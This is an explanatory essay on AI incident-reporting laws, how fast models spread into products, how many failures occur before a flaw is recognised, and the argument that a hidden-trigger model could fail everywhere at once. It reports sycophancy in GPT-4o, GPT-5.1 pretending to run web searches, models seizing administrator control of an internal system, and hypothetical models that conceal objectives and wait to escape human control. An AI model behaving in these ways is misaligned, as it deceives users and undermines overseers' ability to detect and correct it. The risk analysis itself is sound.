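EU law requires developers of general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code of practice sets specific reporting deadlines for companies that sign it.

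Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, describes California's deadlines for reporting incidents, and New York's are in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. To prepare for enforcement, New York has opened registration for large developers, and its attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A large developer that fails to report an incident can face a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for later violations. Illinois has also enacted a law that covers incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

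When a reporting period starts can matter more than how long it lasts. Suppose a developer has enough evidence to suspect an incident on 1 March but doesn't conclude that one occurred until 1 April. The report is due on 16 April in California if the state treats the conclusion as the discovery, and on 4 March in New York if the state applies the earlier of its two triggers. New York's wording therefore gives a company less reason to delay its conclusion. Under either law, a developer that is unaware of any problem has no deadline.

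### Would GPT-4o's flattery have qualified?

None of these rules was in force when OpenAI released the flattering update in April 2025. The same update today would almost certainly not count as a critical safety incident in California, or in New York once its law takes effect. Both states use the same definition, which covers four situations:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
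- a catastrophic risk causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk means a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. OpenAI never lost control of GPT-4o in the ordinary sense, because it could withdraw the update within a day. Even a suicide linked to the chatbot would not clearly fit any of the four situations.

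The EU's definition is broader and, as Sidhu and colleagues explain, includes incidents that directly or indirectly lead to a death or serious harm to someone's health. Flattery alone would not qualify, but a death that resulted from it could. The developer would then have to judge whether its model had contributed to the death, which is what OpenAI disputes in the Raine case.

Most of the other known flaws would not require a report either. Goblin metaphors harmed nobody, and calculator hacking misled users but caused no known serious injury. The closest case under the American laws may be the OpenAI models that gained administrator control of an internal system, but a report would be mandatory only if the models had deceived OpenAI and the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

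### Where the legal reports go

Even when an incident qualifies, integrators may not hear about it. Companies report to government offices, and both American laws exempt those reports from public records requests. California may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute. New York will publish only anonymized, combined information about incidents, in annual reports starting in 2028.

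The reason for this secrecy is that a detailed report could reveal trade secrets or help attackers exploit a weakness before the developer fixes it. But an anonymous summary published a year later won't help an integrator decide whether to keep using a model.

Members of the public can report critical safety incidents too. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the reporting system that California's emergency services office must set up for this, and New York's law requires a similar one. An integrator could use either system, but New York's office must review developers' reports and may choose whether to review the public's.

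Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states share confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. That could help California learn of an incident reported in New York, but companies whose products run on the model would still depend on the developer to tell them.

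## Whether models are built into products faster than their flaws are found

A warning about a flaw in a model comes too late to prevent much harm if thousands of products already run on it. How often that happens depends on how quickly organizations adopt new models. An organization that has never used AI may need months or years to build it into its work, while a company whose product already runs on a language model can replace that model within hours.

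### First adoption takes months or years

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses whether they have recently used AI in any of their functions. According to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, the share that said yes rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% around the end of September 2026, or about 0.7 percentage points a month. OpenAI took about four months to recognize GPT-5.1's goblin metaphors as a problem. At the Census rate, roughly three more businesses in every hundred start using AI in that time.

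Large employers are more likely to use AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, charted the same survey by firm size and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI by October, up from around 30% in February. Among firms with fewer than 50 employees, the share was between 21% and 24%. Counting firms therefore understates how many people work where AI is used. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that 18% of firms used AI around the turn of the year, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees.

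Comparisons with earlier years are unreliable. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services", and about 12% of the largest firms said yes in September 2025. Much of the later increase comes from the broader question that replaced it. Under an executive order, the survey has called the technology "Super Intelligence" since 19 October 2026, which may affect the figures again.

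Businesses have recently been good at predicting their own use of AI. TechInformed describes a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper in which just over 20% of firms expected in late 2025 to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it by the second quarter of 2026. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that expectations and actual use were similarly close in the first half of 2025. A business that plans six months ahead has time to learn about flaws that are already public, but not about the flaws of a model released a week before the business starts using it.

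Other measures give much higher figures. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses pay for an AI product, but its data come from the payments company Ramp, whose customers may not be typical. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on jobs or productivity over three years.

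None of these surveys measures how many products contain a language model. A firm with one chatbot subscription counts the same as one that lets an agent issue refunds, and a firm that builds a model into its product counts once even if millions of people use that product.

Individuals have taken up AI faster than businesses. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025 and over 700 million by that July. In July 2026, OpenAI announced more than a billion active users (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). In early November, OpenAI's Adam Fry said the total had grown from 1 billion to 1.2 billion in two months (Schwartz, *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*, 2026). That is over three million additional users a day, all of whom encounter whatever flaws the current model has.

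### Replacing a model takes hours or days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. The same day, GitHub began offering it in Copilot, an AI coding assistant available in ten products, including code editors, a website and a phone app (GitHub, 2026). Microsoft also added it that day to Foundry, a cloud service that other companies use to build on AI models (Microsoft, 2026). Two days later, the model was rolling out in two of Microsoft's own workplace products (Microsoft, *Available today*, 2026).

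A model can be available in a product without anyone using it. GitHub released Fable 5.2 gradually, and business customers could not use it until an administrator turned it on. An administrator who waits a month lets other customers encounter the flaws first.

Waiting is harder when new models arrive every few weeks. According to GitHub's announcements, Copilot gained Gemini 3.8 Flash on 3 September, Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October and Gemini 4 Carbon on 10 November. A programmer who always chose Google's newest model would have switched after 40 days and again after 28. If Gemini 3.8 Flash had a flaw that took four months to recognize, this programmer would have stopped using the model long before anyone recognized it. Switching would help only if the later models did not share the flaw, but flaws can carry over, as when GPT-5.5 inherited the goblin metaphors from its predecessors.

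Integrators and their customers can't put off changing models forever, because old ones are retired. KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Model Retirements* (2026) lists ten models leaving Copilot: three on 16 November, six on 14 December and one on 18 December. GitHub turns on the replacements by default unless an administrator has disabled that setting. A business customer that does nothing will therefore receive the replacement for a retired model, even though it will never receive Fable 5.2.

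Most individuals also use whichever model is the default. Few people kept using GPT-4o after it stopped being ChatGPT's default, though by then only paying users could select it.

Nearly every flaw in the record thus took longer to discover than it takes to replace a model. The flattery of April 2025 is an exception. Adopting AI for the first time takes longer than discovering many of the flaws did, but a company that does so usually gets a recent model, along with any flaws nobody has recognized yet.

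### How many failures come before recognition

A simple calculation shows how usage affects the discovery of flaws. Let *N* be the number of replies a model writes each day and *p* the share of them that fail because of a particular flaw. Let *q* be the chance that a failure leads to a recognized report, meaning that someone notices and reports it and the developer accepts that it is a flaw.

The model then fails *Np* times a day, and on average *Npq* of those failures lead to recognized reports. The average wait for the first one is

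1/(*Npq*) days

Multiplying this wait by the number of failures a day gives the average number of failures by the time of the first recognized report:

*Np* × 1/(*Npq*) = 1/*q*

*N* and *p* cancel out, so more traffic brings the first recognized report sooner but doesn't change the average number of failures before it. The actual number can be well above the average. By the same arithmetic as the 3/*n* rule for clean tests, there is a 5% chance that 3/*q* failures will pass without a recognized report.

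The next table compares a conspicuous flaw with an inconspicuous one, each in a small product and a very large one. All the inputs are assumptions. Each flaw affects 0.1% of replies, and the developer removes it two days after recognizing it. One in 1,000 failures leads to a recognized report for the conspicuous flaw, and one in 10 million does for the inconspicuous flaw.

| Flaw | Replies a day | Average wait for a recognized report | Failures by then | Failures during removal |
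|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 1 million | 1 day | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Conspicuous | 1 billion | 1.4 minutes | 1,000 | 2 million |
| Inconspicuous | 1 million | 27 years | 10 million | 2,000 |
| Inconspicuous | 1 billion | 10 days | 10 million | 2 million |

In the small product, the model would almost certainly be retired before anyone recognized the inconspicuous flaw. In the large product, the developer recognizes the flaw after ten days on average, but by then it has caused ten million faulty replies.

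The last column grows with traffic because the model keeps failing until the developer removes the flaw. In the large product, nearly all the failures from the conspicuous flaw happen during removal, so the developer could prevent most of them by removing the flaw faster. Faster removal would help much less with the inconspicuous flaw, because five-sixths of its failures happen before anyone recognizes the flaw.

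One real case, GPT-5.1's pretended web searches, suggests that *q* can be even lower than one in 10 million. People were sending ChatGPT over 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to UNU's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. If GPT-5.1 answered a billion messages a day, which is only a guess, and pretended to search in one reply in 310, it did so about 94 million times in the 29 days before OpenAI reported the model's high rate of deception. OpenAI's accounts mention no user complaint that led to the flaw's recognition. If there was none, *q* was probably below 3 in 94 million, or about one in 31 million.

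OpenAI found that flaw through automated review, which doesn't depend on users noticing anything. If 0.1% of replies fail, checking 10,000 random replies a day will turn up about ten failures. But the developer needs access to the replies, and most Claude models in Copilot run under an arrangement in which Anthropic retains no prompts or outputs. By default, Anthropic does retain them for Fable 5.2, to run classifiers that detect harmful use. Certain large customers are exempt until the end of 2026, when Anthropic will require a new system that combines automated safety monitoring with more customer control over the data.

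### Where the model breaks down

The calculation assumes that people report the same share of failures however many there are. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), a study of a large Reddit forum about the chatbot, gives reason to doubt this, because the number of posts did not increase with the number of subscribers. The data include only 89,346 people who posted, typically once, although ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users. Many users complain elsewhere or press the thumbs-down button, so the forum data do not measure *q*. But if traffic doubles and the number of useful reports stays the same, *q* falls by half. The flaw then takes just as long to recognize, and twice as many failures happen before it is recognized.

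In the model, the first credible report is also enough to establish that a flaw exists. Anthropic had many reports in August 2025 and still could not distinguish a fault from normal variation. If a developer needs 50 matching reports before it accepts that a flaw exists, the average wait and the number of failures before recognition are both 50 times larger.

The chance that a failure is reported can also depend on other failures and reports. When people posted screenshots of GPT-4o's flattery, others learned what to look for and became more likely to report it too. Misrouted Claude requests were less likely to be reported because follow-up messages tended to go to the same faulty server, which concentrated the bad answers among fewer people. Ten bad answers to one person are less likely to produce a report than one bad answer to each of ten people, since someone who doesn't notice the first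 may not notice the rest.

The assumption of independence is most wrong when many failures have a common cause. If a flaw appears only after a certain date, *p* is zero until then and may be large afterward. An average of the two values does not help predict when the first report will come.

### How many people received the flattering GPT-4o

The April 2025 update shows roughly how many people a flaw can quickly reach. OpenAI reported 500 million weekly users. If each sent as many messages as the average user did that summer, together they sent about 1.8 billion a day.

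OpenAI says the release ran from Thursday to Friday and the rollback from Monday to Tuesday. If both proceeded evenly from noon to noon, each counts as half a day of full exposure. With the three days between them, the total is four days, or about 7.2 billion replies. If OpenAI recognized the flaw at noon on Sunday, about 4.5 billion of those replies came before then and 2.7 billion after.

How many people received the update depends on how often they used ChatGPT. Someone who used it on one random day of the week had a four in seven chance of receiving the update, and someone who used it on three random days had a 97% chance. The update would have reached about 290 million people if everyone used ChatGPT on one day, and about 490 million if everyone used it on three.

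These estimates are probably too high. People may have sent fewer messages in April than in the summer, weekends may be quieter, and some users had chosen a different model. OpenAI also softened the flattery late on Sunday by changing the system prompt. It never published the share of replies that were sycophantic, but 1% would be 72 million replies.

Complaints began on release day, so OpenAI spent most of the three-day gap assessing the flaw rather than waiting for someone to notice it. A company with more users doesn't necessarily do this faster. If OpenAI took as long over a similar flaw today, with 1.2 billion people using ChatGPT as often as users did in 2025, the total would be about 17 billion replies.

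### The argument from wide embedding

GPT-4o's flattery produced evidence against itself from the first day. Some people who worry about catastrophe from AI are more concerned about a flaw that produces none until the model is in use everywhere. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A developer trains a model that will act against human interests under some condition, and tests before release don't include that condition.
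2. Companies put the model into thousands of products within days, and people come to rely on it for important work.
3. The model behaves well, so users have nothing to report.
4. The condition arises in many places at once, perhaps because of a date, a widely reported event, or a real opportunity to escape human control.
5. Many copies fail together, before anyone has seen a small failure that could serve as a warning.

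The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave an influential version of this argument in the 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like*. Christiano describes AI systems that seek influence and behave well as long as that helps them gain it. Eventually society depends on them so heavily that it could not recover from a "correlated automation failure", in which many automated systems fail together. Christiano suggests that a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack could trigger such a failure.

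A shared cause of failure can change the risk greatly without changing the average number of failures. Suppose 1,000 products each have a 1% chance of failing badly in any given month. If the failures are independent, about ten products fail every month, and investigators can learn from each case. If instead all 1,000 fail together when a shared trigger occurs, and the trigger has a 1% chance of occurring each month, the long-run average is still ten a month. But there is a 70% chance that three years will pass without a failure, and during that time the products will look much safer than in the first case, even though all of them will eventually fail at once.

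Evidence supports parts of the argument. A new model can reach many products on its release day, as Fable 5.2 did, and the experiments with triggers and planted objectives show that tests can miss flaws of these kinds.

There is much less evidence that a released model has a dangerous hidden objective, or that a trigger would affect all its copies together. Without that evidence, the argument shows that a disaster is possible but not that it is likely. The UK AI Security Institute searched for sabotage and confirmed no cases. Products also differ in their system prompts, tools and users, so even a shared trigger might cause failures in only some products.

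Four common replies concern wide use, rollback, staged release and slow adoption.

### Whether wide use exposes flaws in time

Widespread use can expose even a very rare trigger. If a phrase that triggers misconduct appears by chance in one of every 100 million conversations, a model with a billion conversations a day will encounter it about ten times a day. Some of those failures might be obvious enough for someone to report. Flaws with accidental triggers are therefore unlikely to stay dormant for years and then appear everywhere at once, unless the triggers depend on something that hasn't happened yet.

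This reply is weaker against a model that waits for an opportunity, because ordinary conversations don't provide one. But such a model would have to tell real opportunities from false ones, and an early model might judge badly and reveal itself. The crash that exposed misconduct by OpenAI's models on an internal system was the kind of warning that, according to the argument, might never come, although it took over two months.

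Much depends on whether dangerous behavior develops gradually. If weaker models make clumsy attempts first, people will see some of them, but if the first model inclined to act this way is already good at waiting for an opportunity, a clean record is weak evidence that it is safe.

### Whether companies can roll back in time

A developer can roll back any model that it hosts, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but not open weights that others have downloaded. Rollback also can't happen until someone recognizes the flaw, and it doesn't undo what the model did before then. For example, if a coding agent falsely reported that its code passed every test, the faulty code stays in the product after the model is rolled back.

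The earlier model may share the flaw, as the restored GPT-4o did to a lesser degree, or may no longer be good enough for the work. In early testing at GitHub, Fable 5.2 completed hard tasks that earlier models had missed. A company that builds a product around such tasks would lose some of what the product does if it returned to an older model. It would also have to check that its prompts and tools still worked with that model, unless it had kept them up to date for it.

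The cost of rolling back a model affects how much evidence a company will want before it acts. Suppose a suspected flaw would cause $1 billion of harm a day if it is real, and rolling back would cost $10 million a day. Rolling back is worthwhile on average if the chance that the flaw is real is above 1%. If products come to depend on the model and the daily cost of a rollback rises to $100 million, the threshold rises to 10%. A company could then reasonably ignore a warning that it would once have acted on, and might ignore even stronger warnings if it counts only its own losses.

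Users can also resist a model's removal, as they did when OpenAI first removed GPT-4o. They could use GPT-5 instead, and mainly objected to losing a familiar style. Companies whose operations stopped without a model would have a stronger case for keeping it running despite suspected flaws.

Competition between developers makes rollback easier. Copilot offers models from Anthropic and Google, so a programmer who distrusts one company's model can choose another's within seconds. Switching helps less if both models have the same flaw, as with social sycophancy. An automated product that depends on one model's particular behavior is also harder to switch to another model.

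### Whether staged release limits exposure

A developer can limit the number of failures early in a release by first giving the model to a small share of its users. If a service with a billion replies a day gives a new model 1% of its traffic for a week, the model writes 70 million replies. At a failure rate of 0.1%, 70,000 of those replies are failures.

Under the earlier assumptions, those failures produce about 70 recognized reports of the conspicuous flaw, and the developer can fix it before anyone else is exposed. The inconspicuous flaw has less than a 1% chance of producing even one report, so the developer would see no reports of it that week and would release the model to everyone.

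Waiting longer for users to notice would not reduce the average number of failures before recognition, which would still be 1/*q*. Those failures would be spread across 100 times as many days, giving auditors more time. Once the developer recognized the flaw, there would be a hundredth as many failures during its removal as with a full release.

Even a conspicuous flaw can get through a small first stage of a rollout, as GPT-4o's flattery did because OpenAI's A/B test measured users' approval. Such a stage is useful only if someone looks for problems that users might enjoy.

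A staged release would not reveal a hidden trigger if the triggering event did not occur during the trial. It would help with hidden triggers mainly by giving researchers more time to examine the model before many people depend on it.

### Whether organizations adopt too slowly for a catastrophe

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that "the speed of human and organizational change" will limit how fast AI transforms society. A model with a hidden flaw can do less damage if hospitals, banks and power companies take years to give it real authority.

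In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that adoption in safety-critical fields lags decades behind invention. They also address the fear that a system could appear safe in tests and early use but cause harm once it had enough power. They regard such deception as an engineering problem for developers to work on before and after release.

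The adoption surveys mostly support them. In the autumn of 2026, three-quarters of US businesses had not recently used AI, and executives who used it did so only briefly each week. Most firms could have kept operating if every model had stopped working.

Slow adoption provides less protection once an organization has already adopted a language model. A bank might spend three years deciding whether to let a model answer customers, then replace that model in an afternoon because it is being retired. The bank's long review did not cover the replacement. If the bank repeats its original tests on each new model, it keeps some of the benefit of that review, but it could still deploy a model with flaws those tests miss.

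Caution has not always kept flawed tools out of critical work. Medicine adopts technology slowly, yet doctors were using a tool from the health software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before its weakness became clear. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the tool did well in internal validation but performed far worse in hospitals.

Some organizational delays may also shrink. Kapoor and colleagues want to reform institutions that hold back AI's benefits, and ask, for example, whether drug testing could become faster and more efficient. If such reforms succeed, people who rely on institutional delays for safety will have less protection, unless the reformed institutions are also better at finding flaws.

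Besides delay, Kapoor and colleagues favor many defenses against AI risks, including alignment, and they consider society's resilience the most neglected. For companies that build on a model, resilience could mean keeping a second model ready or retaining staff who can do the work without one. Either would make switching off a suspect model less disruptive, so a company could act on a weaker warning.
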